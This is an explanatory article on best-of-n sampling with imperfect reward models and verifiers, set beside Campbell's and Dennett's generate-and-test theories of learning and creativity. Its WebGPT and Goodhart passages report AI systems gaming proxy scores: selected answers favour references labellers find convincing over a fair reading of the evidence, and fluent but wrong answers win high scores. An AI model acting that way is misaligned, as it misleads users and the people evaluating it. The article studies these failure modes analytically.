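# Generate-and-Test Within a Single Query: Best-of-n Sampling and Selection by Imperfect Verifiers

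## Answering one question by drawing many candidates and keeping one

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. The system draws n complete answers to one question, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. OpenAI, in a post about Goodhart's law, gives "rejection sampling" and "reranking" as other names for it. According to *BatchParScale* (2026), drawing several independent candidates and aggregating them is the most common parallel method of using extra computation when answering a question.

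The procedure has two parts. The *generator* is the model that produces the candidates, each of which is a complete answer. The *tester* accepts, rejects or scores them, and may be a set of program tests, a proof checker or a second model.

### How one prompt gives many answers

A language model takes in a text and puts out a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the answer y, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

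P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A prompt fixes a probability distribution over complete texts. The answer a user sees is one draw from that distribution, and a second draw may differ. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, leave out the details of token-by-token generation and treat the model as a map from prompts to distributions over responses, which is all that best-of-n requires of a generator.

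How much the draws differ depends on the *temperature*, a number T that the operator sets. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by T before turning the scores into probabilities. If the only two possible tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the most probable token comes up every time, so every draw gives the same answer and the tester has nothing to choose between. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, measured how the best temperature changes with the number of draws from Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. For a version with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 when the model had one try at a problem, and 0.8 when it had a hundred tries and a single correct program was enough.

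### Draw, score, return

Written out, the procedure is short.

1. Draw candidates y₁, …, yₙ independently from the generator's distribution P(· | x).
2. Compute the tester's score r̂(x, yᵢ) for each candidate.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score.

These steps involve no training. No candidate influences another, so they can all be generated in parallel. The method takes roughly n times the computation of a single answer, plus the computation for scoring. The choice of selector affects correctness only when the candidates include both right and wrong answers, so *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares selectors, at n = 32, only on questions where the samples include at least one of each.

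The score r̂ is the *proxy score*. *True quality*, which Yu and colleagues write r*, is what the user wants from the answer, such as correctness or usefulness. The system has no access to r* when it answers, so it uses r̂ instead. Experimenters can get closer to r* with known answers, hidden tests or paid human judges, but even these measures may differ from it. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that human preferences "can fail to measure what we really care about" but sets the issue aside.

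*Goodhart's law* is a saying from economics. In that post's wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Best-of-n makes the proxy score a target because the system uses that score alone to choose which answer to return.

Versions of the procedure differ mainly in their tester. For open-ended requests with no known answer to check against, the usual tester is a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Best-of-n in the narrow sense usually means selection by a reward model. For mathematics and other questions with a definite answer, the candidates can be reranked by a verifier, a model trained or prompted to judge whether a candidate is correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the rule as returning the candidate with the largest verifier score, and credits Cobbe and colleagues'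 2021 work with making it central to mathematical reasoning. When the candidates are programs, a system can draw a very large number of them, run them, and discard all that fail a set of tests, as DeepMind's AlphaCode did with competition problems. Such tests only pass or fail a candidate, so another rule has to choose among those that pass.

Like best-of-n sampling, majority voting (also known as self-consistency) draws n answers, but it returns the most common final answer. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) classifies it as a method that uses no verifier, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a weak verifier built from the model's own distribution, which can fail when many samples reflect the same misconception.

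### An invented example

Suppose a generator is asked how much two adults and three children pay in total at a cinema where a ticket costs £8 and children pay half price. The correct answer is £28. The generator produces five candidates, and a reward model scores each between 0 and 1. The candidates and scores are made up.

| Draw | Candidate | Proxy score | True verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two short lines of working; £28 | 0.62 | right |
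| 2 | Charges everyone the full price; £40 | 0.35 | wrong |
| 3 | Right method, slip in the addition; £26 | 0.41 | wrong |
| 4 | Clear numbered steps and a closing check, but takes half off every ticket; £20 | 0.81 | wrong |
| 5 | Right but rambling; £28 | 0.55 | right |

With n = 2 the system compares the first two candidates and returns £28. With n = 5 it returns £20, because the fourth candidate is fluent and well laid out, which raises its score from the reward model. The reward model is still useful, since it scores the right candidate higher in four of the table's six pairs of a right and a wrong candidate. But its mistakes are at the top of the ranking, and best-of-n returns only the highest-scoring candidate.

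The order of the draws was convenient, but considering every possible subset of the five removes the effect of that order. OpenAI's post recommends this method for estimating best-of-n performance from a fixed set of samples. Of the ten possible pairs, seven contain a right answer, and in five a right answer has the higher score.

| n | Subsets containing a right answer | Subsets whose top scorer is right |
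|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 90% | 40% |
| 4 | 100% | 20% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% |

The middle column is *coverage*, the chance that at least one of k candidates is correct, whether or not the tester selects it. The literature on code also calls this pass@k. Chen and colleagues estimate it for each problem by the same counting of subsets. If c of N samples are correct, the estimate is 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Here, with k = 2, that is 1 − 3/10. Adding candidates never lowers coverage, but the right-hand column, which shows what the user experiences, rises a little and then falls to zero.

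The numbers in this example are invented, so they don't show how often this happens, and the collapse depends on the verifier overrating one of the five candidates. A majority vote over the same candidates would have returned £28, which got two votes, while the other three answers got one each.

### Early uses

Much of the present practice goes back to OpenAI papers from 2020 and 2021. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Labellers chose the better of two summaries, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The team mainly used reinforcement learning to train the summariser further towards high-scoring output. As a "simple alternative", they used best-of-n, drawing between 8 and 512 summaries at temperature 0.7 from a model trained only to imitate human summaries and keeping the one with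 the highest score. Some of the summaries selected this way then went to labellers for comparison and helped train later reward models.

The same team also used best-of-n to compare testers. When they selected by ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected by a reward model. They had trained the reward model on a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries, and they thought it unclear how far one could optimise against it before its evaluations became useless. They also measured a bias towards longer summaries. When a human edit had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

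In their 2021 work on Codex, Chen and colleagues measured both how often a model's samples include a correct program and how often a selector picks one. They wrote 164 programming problems with unit tests, small checks that run a program on given inputs and compare the output with the expected one. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each, and with 100 samples each it produced at least one passing program for 70.2%. A further-trained version, Codex-S, solved 37.7% with one sample. With 100 samples, it solved 77.5% when the team selected programs using the unit tests, and 44.5% when they selected by the model's average log-probability per token, a rough measure of how expected the text is to the model. The log-probability heuristic therefore achieved about a sixth of the improvement that selecting with the tests did. Ranking by total log-probability could do slightly worse than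 picking at random. The 77.5% comes from selecting with the same tests that defined success, so a user who has no such tests cannot obtain that figure.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) made best-of-n the main method of a question-answering system. They trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" using a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages, and then wrote an answer citing those passages. It learned to do this from about 6,000 human demonstrations, and the team trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons between answers. They then tried two ways of improving the answers against that reward model: reinforcement learning, and best-of-n with 4, 16 or 64 answers.

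Best-of-n did better than reinforcement learning. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the plain imitation model 68% of the time, while they preferred the answers of the model trained by reinforcement learning to that same baseline 58% of the time. These figures come from separate comparisons, not a direct one between the two methods. Adding reinforcement learning to best-of-n brought little gain. People also preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, more often than imitation alone would suggest.

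This comparison between selection and training was unequal because the best-of-64 system used far more computation on each question. Nakano and colleagues suggest that having many attempts may have helped in itself, and that the reward model could judge the findings with hindsight because each attempt could visit different websites. They also suggest that the reward model may have been harder for best-of-n to exploit because it had learned mostly from the output of imitation and best-of-n models. Finally, they point out that reinforcement learning needs careful tuning, while best-of-n needs none. They found it efficient to use some best-of-n, "but not too much", with 4 answers for their smallest model and 64 for their largest.

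WebGPT provides a real example similar to the £20 answer. Given a trick question about whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, the best-of-64 system replied that one can make a wish come true by the power of thought. The team presented this as a failure and noted that the system sometimes quoted highly unreliable sources on such questions. They did not show that any of the 63 candidates that the reward model ranked lower was better. They warned that their procedure encourages models to choose references that labellers will find convincing, even if those references do not reflect a fair assessment of the evidence.

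### Present use

Software engineering is now a prominent application. In June 2025 OpenAI added best-of-n to its coding agent, also called Codex. According to the announcement, as reproduced in the forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, users can "pick the best approach" from several responses to one task, so a person does the testing. *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (2026), a developer's blog post, reports two to four attempts per prompt.

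Other systems automate the choice. All Hands AI's *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (2025) describes an agent that attempts a software repair several times. The system discards patches that fail tests and returns the attempt that a trained critic scores highest. The paper reports that the agent solved 60.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues, with one attempt and 66.4% with five. A system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab samples ten candidate edits per issue, each with a test that the model wrote for it. It uses the tests to vote on which three edits to keep, and a model then selects one.

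Theorists still study the plain version. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, define it much as Stiennon and colleagues did, and add that its effectiveness depends critically on the quality of the reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a weak verifier may select a confidently wrong answer from a larger set. Yu and colleagues found this in practice when they had a reward model choose among a small model's answers to a standard set of school word problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% but fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. The generator had not changed, and the larger sets could only have made a right answer more likely to be present, so the drop came from the reward model's selections.

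## Generate-and-test as a general account of improvement

Psychologists and philosophers studied the procedure of producing variants and keeping the ones that pass a test long before anyone applied it to language models. *The trial-and-error method*, an entry in the online systems theory reference Principia Cybernetica Web, gives several names for it: the philosopher Karl Popper's "trial and error-elimination", the psychologist Donald Campbell's "blind variation and selective retention", and "generate and test", from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's theory of problem solving. Campbell and the philosopher Daniel Dennett claimed that this procedure underlies every gain in knowledge or adaptation. Whether their claim implies that best-of-n improves answers depends on what it assumes about the tester.

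### Campbell's claim

Campbell wanted to explain fit. Organisms fit their environments, what we see mostly fits what is there, and scientific theories fit the world well enough to predict it. He thought that all three had the same explanation, and he set it out in a 1960 article on creative thought. Cziko, in *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of his book *Without Miracles*, quotes the central claim: blind variation and selective retention is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". The process has three requirements:

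1. a source of variation;
2. a consistent selection process;
3. a means of preserving the variations that the process selects.

In biological evolution, mutation supplies variation, the environment selects among the variants, and reproduction preserves the selected ones. Best-of-n uses random sampling for variation and a tester for selection. The system preserves one candidate by returning it, but no later candidate descends from it.

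Campbell called variation "blind" because gaining knowledge means going beyond what one already knows. Someone who could tell in advance which step would succeed would already have the knowledge, so the search has to include what he called "fumbling in the dark". Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, notes that Campbell never required variation to be random but also never defined blindness precisely, which helped keep the theory in dispute for half a century.

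Cziko warns that if new knowledge is defined as knowledge nobody could have foreseen, the theory is true by definition and explains nothing. But Campbell's 1960 claim is about how knowledge actually arises, and it could be false. He was arguing against the view in British philosophy that the mind acquires knowledge passively, by absorbing associations between the things it perceives. If some creatures do learn that way, his claim needs at least some qualification.

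Campbell used the *vicarious selector* to explain why most learning doesn't look like fumbling. Principia Cybernetica Web describes it as stored knowledge that tests new trials internally, before the environment can. In their *Evolution and Cognition* preface to Campbell's last paper, Callebaut and Riedl (1997) quote the example of pleasure and pain. Natural selection has shaped these sensations so that an animal that repeats whatever feels good will normally do what helps it survive and reproduce. The sensations stand in for natural selection and work much faster. In best-of-n, a reward model similarly stands in for the people whose choices it was trained on.

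Campbell's second requirement is a consistent selector, which need not be an accurate one. Selection that always favours the same property will produce more of that property, whatever it is. Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries consistently, by word overlap, and quality still peaked early. Campbell stated that surviving selection does not make a belief true. Heyes and Frankel, who edited his last paper, report that he observed that religious beliefs can also be products of selection, and that many selection processes in science work against the truth of its theories. His theory therefore doesn't guarantee that a system that meets the three requirements will give better answers.

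### Dennett's argument

Dennett reached a similar conclusion to Campbell's by asking what could count as an explanation of intelligence. The title of his paper, *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away* (Dennett, 1974), refers to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's principle that animals repeat behaviour that has succeeded and abandon behaviour that has failed. The paper opens with the poet Paul Valéry's remark that "it takes two to invent anything." Valéry meant two parts of a single inventor, one that makes up combinations and one that chooses among them, and he thought that genius lay mostly in the choosing. Dennett finds this plausible and asks why. But a chooser who recognises a good idea on sight seems to need as much intelligence as the inventor did.

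The argument can be set out in four steps.

1. An explanation of intelligence may not presuppose intelligence. If an inventor succeeds because of an inner chooser who understands the problem, then someone still has to explain the chooser.
2. Selection among unintelligent variants meets this demand. The variants arise without foresight, their consequences determine which of them last, and neither stage needs anyone who understands what is going on.
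3. Nothing else meets it.
4. So generate-and-test lies at the bottom of all adaptive improvement.

The first step is hard to reject, and Darwin's theory of natural selection supports the second. Together they establish only that generate-and-test is one way to get intelligence from unintelligent parts. The conclusion also needs the third step, which is a claim about every process that anyone might discover. In a reply to the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck more than forty years later, Dennett (2018) still held that something like natural selection must recur in any "non-question-begging account of learning or intelligence". Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in a paper that Bickhard finished after Campbell's death, made the milder claim that variation and selection is in general the best explanation of fit.

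The words "at the bottom" allow for intelligence higher up. A generator may produce good ideas from the start if an earlier, less intelligent process of selection explains its skill. In best-of-n, the generator normally writes competent answers already, and the tester is often a language model too. Dennett's argument implies that earlier selection produced their competence, but it gives no reason to expect that one more round of selection, with this tester, will add to it.

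### Four kinds of creature

In two 1990s books, *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* and *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett arranged the ways of carrying out generate-and-test into a tower of four levels. *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) summarises them. An invented example of an animal and a poisonous berry can illustrate each level.

A *Darwinian creature* has a fixed set of behaviours. Some individuals are born liking a poisonous berry and others are not. Those that like it die, so over generations the species comes to avoid the berry without any individual learning to. A *Skinnerian creature*, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, learns by trial and error during its life. It eats a berry, falls ill and, if it survives, avoids berries afterwards.

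A *Popperian creature* tests an action in its head first. It predicts that eating the berry would make it ill, so it leaves the berry alone. In Popper's phrase, our theories "die in our stead". A *Gregorian creature*, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, uses thinking tools that others have made, above all language. When somebody tells it that the berry is poisonous, it benefits from a trial that another individual made.

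Each successive level makes a failed variant less harmful, but moves the test further from what finally matters to the animal. Only Darwinian selection tests variants directly by survival and reproduction. A Skinnerian creature relies on its sense of reward, and a Popperian creature on its expectations of what an action would lead to.

### Learning without trial and error

Godfrey-Smith's main objection is that the tower leaves out a kind of learning. Pavlov's dogs heard a bell before food arrived, and after enough repetitions they responded to the bell as they did to the food. They had learned that one event predicts another without trying out various responses and keeping the one that was rewarded. Godfrey-Smith calls animals with this capacity *Humean creatures*, after David Hume, who described how ideas that occur together come to prompt each other.

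The mechanism can be very simple. Suppose a neuron A, which responds to food, can make a neuron C fire, and C produces the response. A neuron B, which responds to the bell, has a connection to C that is too weak to make it fire. If B is regularly active when C fires, and connections strengthen between neurons that fire together, B will eventually be able to make C fire by itself. The animal's behaviour has become better adapted to its surroundings without the animal ever producing a range of variants and discarding the failures. The mechanism does not presuppose any intelligence either, so it is a counterexample to the third step of Dennett's argument, at least if that step is a claim about how learning works while it is happening.

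Learning by association is also common. In a review of invertebrate research that Godfrey-Smith draws on, it appears in nearly every group of animals with a left and a right side, including a nematode worm with 302 neurons. Reports of trial-and-error learning are patchier. Researchers have reported it in bees and crabs, for example, but not in spiders or wasps, which can learn by association. Godfrey-Smith warns that a missing report may only mean that nobody ran the right experiment. If the pattern is real, though, natural selection produced learning by association, which does not itself work by selection, before it produced trial-and-error learning.

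Trial and error is worth having partly because association alone can't produce an action. A rat that knows only which events go together may learn that food follows when a lever goes down, but that knowledge can't make it press the lever. It would have to wait for a press to happen and then expect food. Learning to press the lever takes trial and error, in which something first produces the action and its good result then makes the action more likely.

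Cziko makes a similar concession about Campbell. Some processes achieve fit by *instruction*, meaning that the environment shapes the thing directly. For example, a locksmith can push a blank key into a lock and use the marks left on it to cut a key that works. Cziko classes Pavlovian learning as possibly instructive, and backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, as more clearly so. He still credits selection with the origin of any such mechanism, and Godfrey-Smith likewise grants that selection has a kind of overall primacy. This supports only a much weaker version of Dennett's conclusion, because the fact that evolution by selection produced the capacity to learn doesn't determine whether a particular improvement today must come from generating and testing.

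Godfrey-Smith also doubts that the capacities above the Skinnerian level form a tower. He thinks several of them, including abstraction, causal reasoning, mental mapping and imitation, may have evolved separately. Bees can learn to choose the larger of two objects and apply the rule to new objects, but they probably have no rich notion of cause. In one experiment with a puzzle box, New Caledonian crows learned well enough from rewards but missed a shortcut that their training should have revealed to any animal that reasoned about causes. Two-year-old children found it. Stingrays and tortoises have shown signs of imitation, so an animal does not need to be able to run experiments in its head before it can learn from others.

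Godfrey-Smith also objects to where Dennett draws the line for a Popperian creature. In some passages Dennett counts any animal that uses information to filter its actions before trying them, which includes fish. But association alone can provide such a filter. Godfrey-Smith argues that for the process to remain one of variation and selection, the animal needs an internal part that assesses the consequences of each option, and a testing phase separate from the generating phase. He thinks people meet this demanding standard but is unsure whether any other animal does.

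Dennett's comment on Clatterbuck bears on these doubts, though hers were somewhat different. He says that the four creatures are deliberate caricatures, with intermediate cases between them. A rudimentary Popperian creature may rank its options by the immediate feeling each arouses, a sort of good or bad smell. His extreme example is the Garcia effect, in which a rat that has once been sick after eating a certain food avoids it from then on. Dennett says such a rat is easy to trick because it depends on the smell, "a cheap substitute for a more comprehending model". This reply answers the complaint that the levels are too neat fairly well, but it is less effective against the case of association. Dennett agrees with Clatterbuck that Darwin expected associative learning to explain too much about human minds, but associative learning can be too weak to explain them and still be a way of improving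 without trial and error.

### Where best-of-n belongs

At first glance, best-of-n seems Popperian. The system generates many candidates, rejects nearly all of them with a test the user never sees, and returns only the one that passes. The generating and testing phases are also entirely separate, as Godfrey-Smith requires.

The comparison is weaker for assessing consequences. In the cinema example, the reward model gave the £20 answer its highest score without working out what the family would pay. That is much more like Dennett's ranking by smell than like an experiment in the head. A verifier that solves the problem itself would come closer to the Popperian standard. A Popperian creature also acts on its choice and can learn from the result, whereas a best-of-n query ends when the system returns the answer.

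If the candidates are programs, a system can test them by running them in a real interpreter, so the test lies partly outside the system. Each run is an actual trial, though in a sheltered environment, and is closer to a Skinnerian creature's attempt than to imagination. But a Skinnerian creature changes when it fails, while the generator in plain best-of-n keeps the same probabilities even after a thousand failed programs.

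In *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), an essay on language and evolution, van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro argue that language models are Darwinian creatures, which places the generator alone at the bottom of the tower. They describe training as very fast evolution, in which the training text is the environment, errors in predicting the next word supply the selection pressure, and each small adjustment of the model's parameters is a mutation. They doubt that the models are Popperian, because the "reasoning" of recent versions seems to them a long way from an internal model of the world. Their doubt concerns the model by itself, whereas best-of-n adds a separate tester.

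Their comparison holds within a query, where the generator is like an animal with a fixed set of behaviours, but it is less convincing as a description of training. Mutations occur without regard to whether they will help, whereas gradient descent uses the model's errors to calculate which way to move each parameter. There is also no population of rival models from which the environment removes the worst. Cziko's classification of backpropagation as instruction seems more accurate, and a model that learns which words tend to follow which others has a good deal in common with a Humean creature. Reinforcement learning, which some developers use as a later stage of training, is a better match for generate-and-test and would count as Skinnerian, because it samples whole answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

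The system is also partly Gregorian. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro point out that Gregorian creatures wrote the text in the training data, and a reward model learns from people's judgements. Best-of-n therefore has features from all four levels, and the label "Popperian" fits how the system handles a query better than it fits how the system acquired its abilities.

The Popperian comparison is still the most useful one, because it shows what the gain depends on. A Popperian creature benefits from its inner test only as far as the test resembles the world. Suppose that a share g of the actions it thinks of would work. Its inner test passes a working action with probability a and a failing action with probability b. If it thinks of actions independently and takes the first one that passes, the chance that this action works is

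g × a / (g × a + (1 − g) × b).

Suppose g is 0.2, so that acting on the first idea that comes to mind works one time in five. With a good inner test, which passes working actions with probability a = 0.9 and failing ones with probability b = 0.1, the chance rises to 69%. If the test passes both equally often, the chance stays at 20%. If the test favours failing actions, with a at 0.3 and b at 0.6, the chance falls to 11%, so the creature would do better to act on its first idea.

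The formula does not include the number of actions the creature considers. Considering more actions makes it more likely that one will pass the test, but does not improve the quality of those that pass. Considering more candidates is riskier in best-of-n with a scoring tester, because the tester's worst overestimates have more influence as n grows. The creature also gets little feedback for correcting its test. It sees the results of the actions it takes, but not what a wrongly rejected action would have achieved. A Skinnerian creature that happened to try that action would have found out.

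## In what sense the candidates are blind variation

*Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (Simonton, 2013) quotes two hints from Campbell's 1960 article about what he meant by "blind". Blind variations are "independent of the environmental conditions of the occasion of their occurrence". They are also uncorrelated with the solution, so a correct trial is no more likely at one point in a series than at another, and no more likely than an incorrect trial. Best-of-n sampling meets only part of this description, so it helps to separate three senses of "blind".

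1. *Blind to success*: the chance that the generator produces an answer is unrelated to the chance that the answer is right.
2. *Blind to the other candidates*: how earlier candidates fared has no influence on later ones.
3. *Blind to the tester*: nothing about the tester has shaped the generator.

### How samples from a model compare

A language model's samples are not blind to success, because training makes plausible answers more probable, and plausible answers are right far more often than arbitrary ones. A string of random characters would almost never pass a set of unit tests, whereas Codex often passed them with a single sample. The samples also depend on the occasion, since the prompt affects every token of the answer.

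A generator can still be biased in the wrong direction on a particular question. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. The model solved the average problem on 27% of its tries, but on 44 of the problems nearly all of its probability was on wrong answers.

In best-of-n, the candidates are fully blind to each other because each is drawn independently. The best of a hundred is therefore as likely to be the first as the last. A system that shows the model its failed attempts and asks for a revision loses this independence. Simonton does not count such iterative methods as producing independent blind variations, because each step corrects the error of the one before.

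Candidates drawn independently can still be alike. They all come from one distribution, so a misconception that is probable on one draw is equally probable on the next. Switching to another model may not help much. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the per-problem success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B, so the two models mostly had trouble with the same problems.

Whether the candidates are blind to the tester depends on how the developers trained the generator. A model that has only learned to imitate human text produces candidates that are nearly blind to a proof checker. In Stiennon and colleagues' best-of-n system, the summariser and the reward model both reflected human taste, but the summariser had not learned from the reward model. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model removes this kind of blindness, and a prompt that states the tester's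 criteria at least reduces it.

Blindness to the tester matters most for Goodhart effects. If the tester has not influenced the generator, the generator produces answers that benefit from the tester's mistakes only by accident. Training the generator to score highly with that tester can make such answers common.

### Blindness as a matter of degree

To make blindness precise, Simonton describes each idea a person might have by three numbers between 0 and 1:

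- p, the initial probability that the person produces the idea;
- u, its utility, or how well it works when tested;
- v, the person's prior knowledge of that utility.

The closer v is to zero, the blinder the idea. When James Watson was working out how the four bases of DNA pair, he knew that one of four arrangements would work but not which one. Simonton puts v at about 0.25 for each arrangement, so Watson's search was mostly but not completely blind.

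Simonton then defines an idea's creativity as originality times utility times non-obviousness:

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v).

The formula multiplies its terms, so an idea that scores zero on any of them has zero creativity. In his example, an original idea (p = 0.1) that works well (u = 0.9) and began as an informed hunch (v = 0.5) scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.41. He also defines *sightedness* as p × u × v. A mathematician who applies the quadratic formula produces the right method at once and knows it will work, so sightedness is 1 and creativity is 0.

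In 2013 Simonton measured blindness as one minus sightedness, but by 2022 he preferred to use v alone. The later choice is better because, under the earlier one, an idea known to be useless has a sightedness of zero and so counts as completely blind, unless one excludes such ideas from the start, as he did.

The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner argued that blindness does not come in degrees, because any bias towards success makes variation directed. Simonton replied that people who are legally blind can see to different extents, but this is little more than a play on the word. His better reason for allowing degrees is that Kronfeldner took her definition from the biology of mutation, while Campbell's theory does not depend on an analogy with biology. Samples from language models are another reason to allow degrees, since they are neither random guesses nor certain successes.

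A more serious difficulty is that creativity and blindness both increase with (1 − v), so the formula makes creative ideas blind by definition. Simonton denies that this makes the theory empty, citing a simulation in which sighted ideas all had low creativity while blind ones ranged from the least creative to the most. But he calculated both quantities from his own formulas for 10,000 hypothetical combinations of p, u and v, so its results can only reflect what the definitions imply.

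The theory makes predictions that could fail. It predicts that creative people will usually go through many useless ideas, and that quality will not rise steadily from one idea to the next. Simonton accepts that it would be false as a general theory of exceptional creativity if highly creative people typically got their best ideas on the first try. Best-of-n cannot test the prediction about order, because independent draws guarantee no trend in quality.

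Most uses of best-of-n don't aim at creativity in this sense. In the cinema example, the right answer was useful but neither original nor surprising. Still, v is the part of the account that carries over. If a generator reliably put its probability on the right answer, a test would add nothing.

### Gabora's objection

In *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity*, the psychologist Liane Gabora (2011) argues that selection is the wrong explanation when generation is biased. Natural selection is a good explanation of why black moths become more common on black trees, because mutation does not favour black moths where they are needed. If it did, the bias in mutation would account for the change and selection would explain little. Expertise, strategy and association bias people's ideas in this way, so she thinks these biases, rather than selection, make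 ideas improve. She writes that creative minds generate "few possibilities intelligently".

In *Why Blind-Variation Selective-Retention is an Inappropriate Explanatory Framework for Creativity*, Gabora (2014) asks what variation and selection adds to more conventional theories in which people first generate ideas and then explore them. She considers the claim of blindness almost empty, because creators obviously don't know at the outset exactly how they will succeed.

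Simonton's first reply missed the point. In a 2007 passage that Gabora quotes, he protested that no Darwinian theory requires random selection, and she answered that she had meant random variation. He has since dropped the claims that variation must be random and that the theory is Darwinian, and he calls both his own distortions of Campbell. He still holds that someone who does not know whether an idea will work has to test it, however much expertise went into producing it. An idea with p = 0.5, u = 1 and v = 0.5 scores 0.25 for both creativity and sightedness, so it is guided and blind at the same time.

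Gabora (2016) observed in *Honing Theory* that, after these revisions, the theory no longer appears to be evolutionary. That seems fair, but it doesn't affect Simonton's point about testing.

With a language model, one can measure how much the generator's bias towards good programs and the selection among its samples each contribute. Codex-S solved about twice as many problems when unit tests chose among 100 samples as it did with one sample, so bias and selection contributed about equally, and both are needed to explain the result in this case. Gabora's requirement that variation be unbiased applies to explanations of change over many generations, whereas a best-of-n query has only one.

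Another of her objections doesn't apply to best-of-n. She argues that each idea a person has changes the standard they use to judge the next, so successive ideas never compete on equal terms. In best-of-n, the tester applies the same standard to every candidate.

### How much selection could add

Coverage puts a limit on what selection can achieve. Let p now stand for the chance that a single candidate is correct. One candidate is wrong with probability 1 − p. Since the draws are independent, all n are wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and coverage is

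1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A perfect tester would raise the success rate from p to this figure. With ten candidates, selection could add at most the following.

| Chance that one candidate is right | Coverage with 10 candidates | Most that selection can add |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9 points |
| 10% | 65% | 55 points |
| 27% | 96% | 69 points |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50 points |
| 90% | almost 100% | 10 points |

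Gabora's objection is strongest in the bottom row, where the generator is so good that selection can improve the results only slightly. Selection also helps little when right answers are very rare, because there is seldom one to select. It can help most when the generator is right about a quarter of the time.

High coverage doesn't always mean the generator is good. Random guessing on a four-option question reaches 94% coverage after ten guesses. When there are few possible answers, completely blind variation covers them quickly, and all the knowledge has to come from the tester.

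### Why coverage rises more slowly over many problems

The formula is exact for one problem but gives the wrong result when applied to the average success rate over many problems. By Iyengar's figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ten tries would give 96% coverage if every MATH problem had a 27% success rate, but coverage is only 61% when calculated from each problem's measured rate.

Most of the difference comes from the 44 problems that the model almost never solved. Suppose, for simplicity, that its success rate on them was zero and that the other 84 problems were equally hard. For the overall average to be 27%, its rate on those 84 must be 27% × 128/84, or 41%. Ten tries would then solve 99.5% of the 84 problems, or 65% of the full set, and most of the extra tries would go to problems that the model would have solved without them. That 65% is close to the measured 61%, and differences in difficulty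 among the 84 can explain the rest.

As Iyengar recounts, Brown and colleagues showed in 2024 that coverage in mathematics, code and formal proofs grows roughly as a power law in the number of samples. Schaeffer and colleagues explained this in 2025 by the distribution of success rates across problems. If a problem has success rate p, the chance that all n tries fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially with n and is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. After n tries, the problems still unsolved are mainly those with a success rate of about 1/n or less. How fast coverage grows therefore depends on how many problems have success rates very close to zero.

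If the density of problems with success rate p behaves like c × p^(α − 1) near p = 0, where c and α are constants, the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to n^(−α). If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, α = 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(n + 1), or about 9% after ten tries and 1% after a hundred. If every problem had a success rate of 50%, which gives the same average, only 0.1% would remain unsolved after ten tries. The unsolved share falls more slowly when more problems have success rates near zero. At α = 0.5, cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many tries.

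Coverage stays below 100% if the model has no chance of solving some problems. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually reached 98% coverage, but majority voting over its samples stayed near 43%. The main obstacle there was selecting the right answers, which were present for most problems but usually weren't the most common.

### What makes extra candidates redundant

A low temperature makes candidates repeat each other. Suppose a generator chooses among three answers that differ in one token, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and only the least probable answer is right. Ten draws at temperature 1 have a 65% chance of including it. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 91%, 7% and 2%, and the chance that ten draws include the right answer falls to 17%. If the most probable answer were right instead, the lower temperature would raise the success rate of a single draw from 70% to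 91%. This is why Codex did best at a low temperature with one try and at a high temperature with a hundred.

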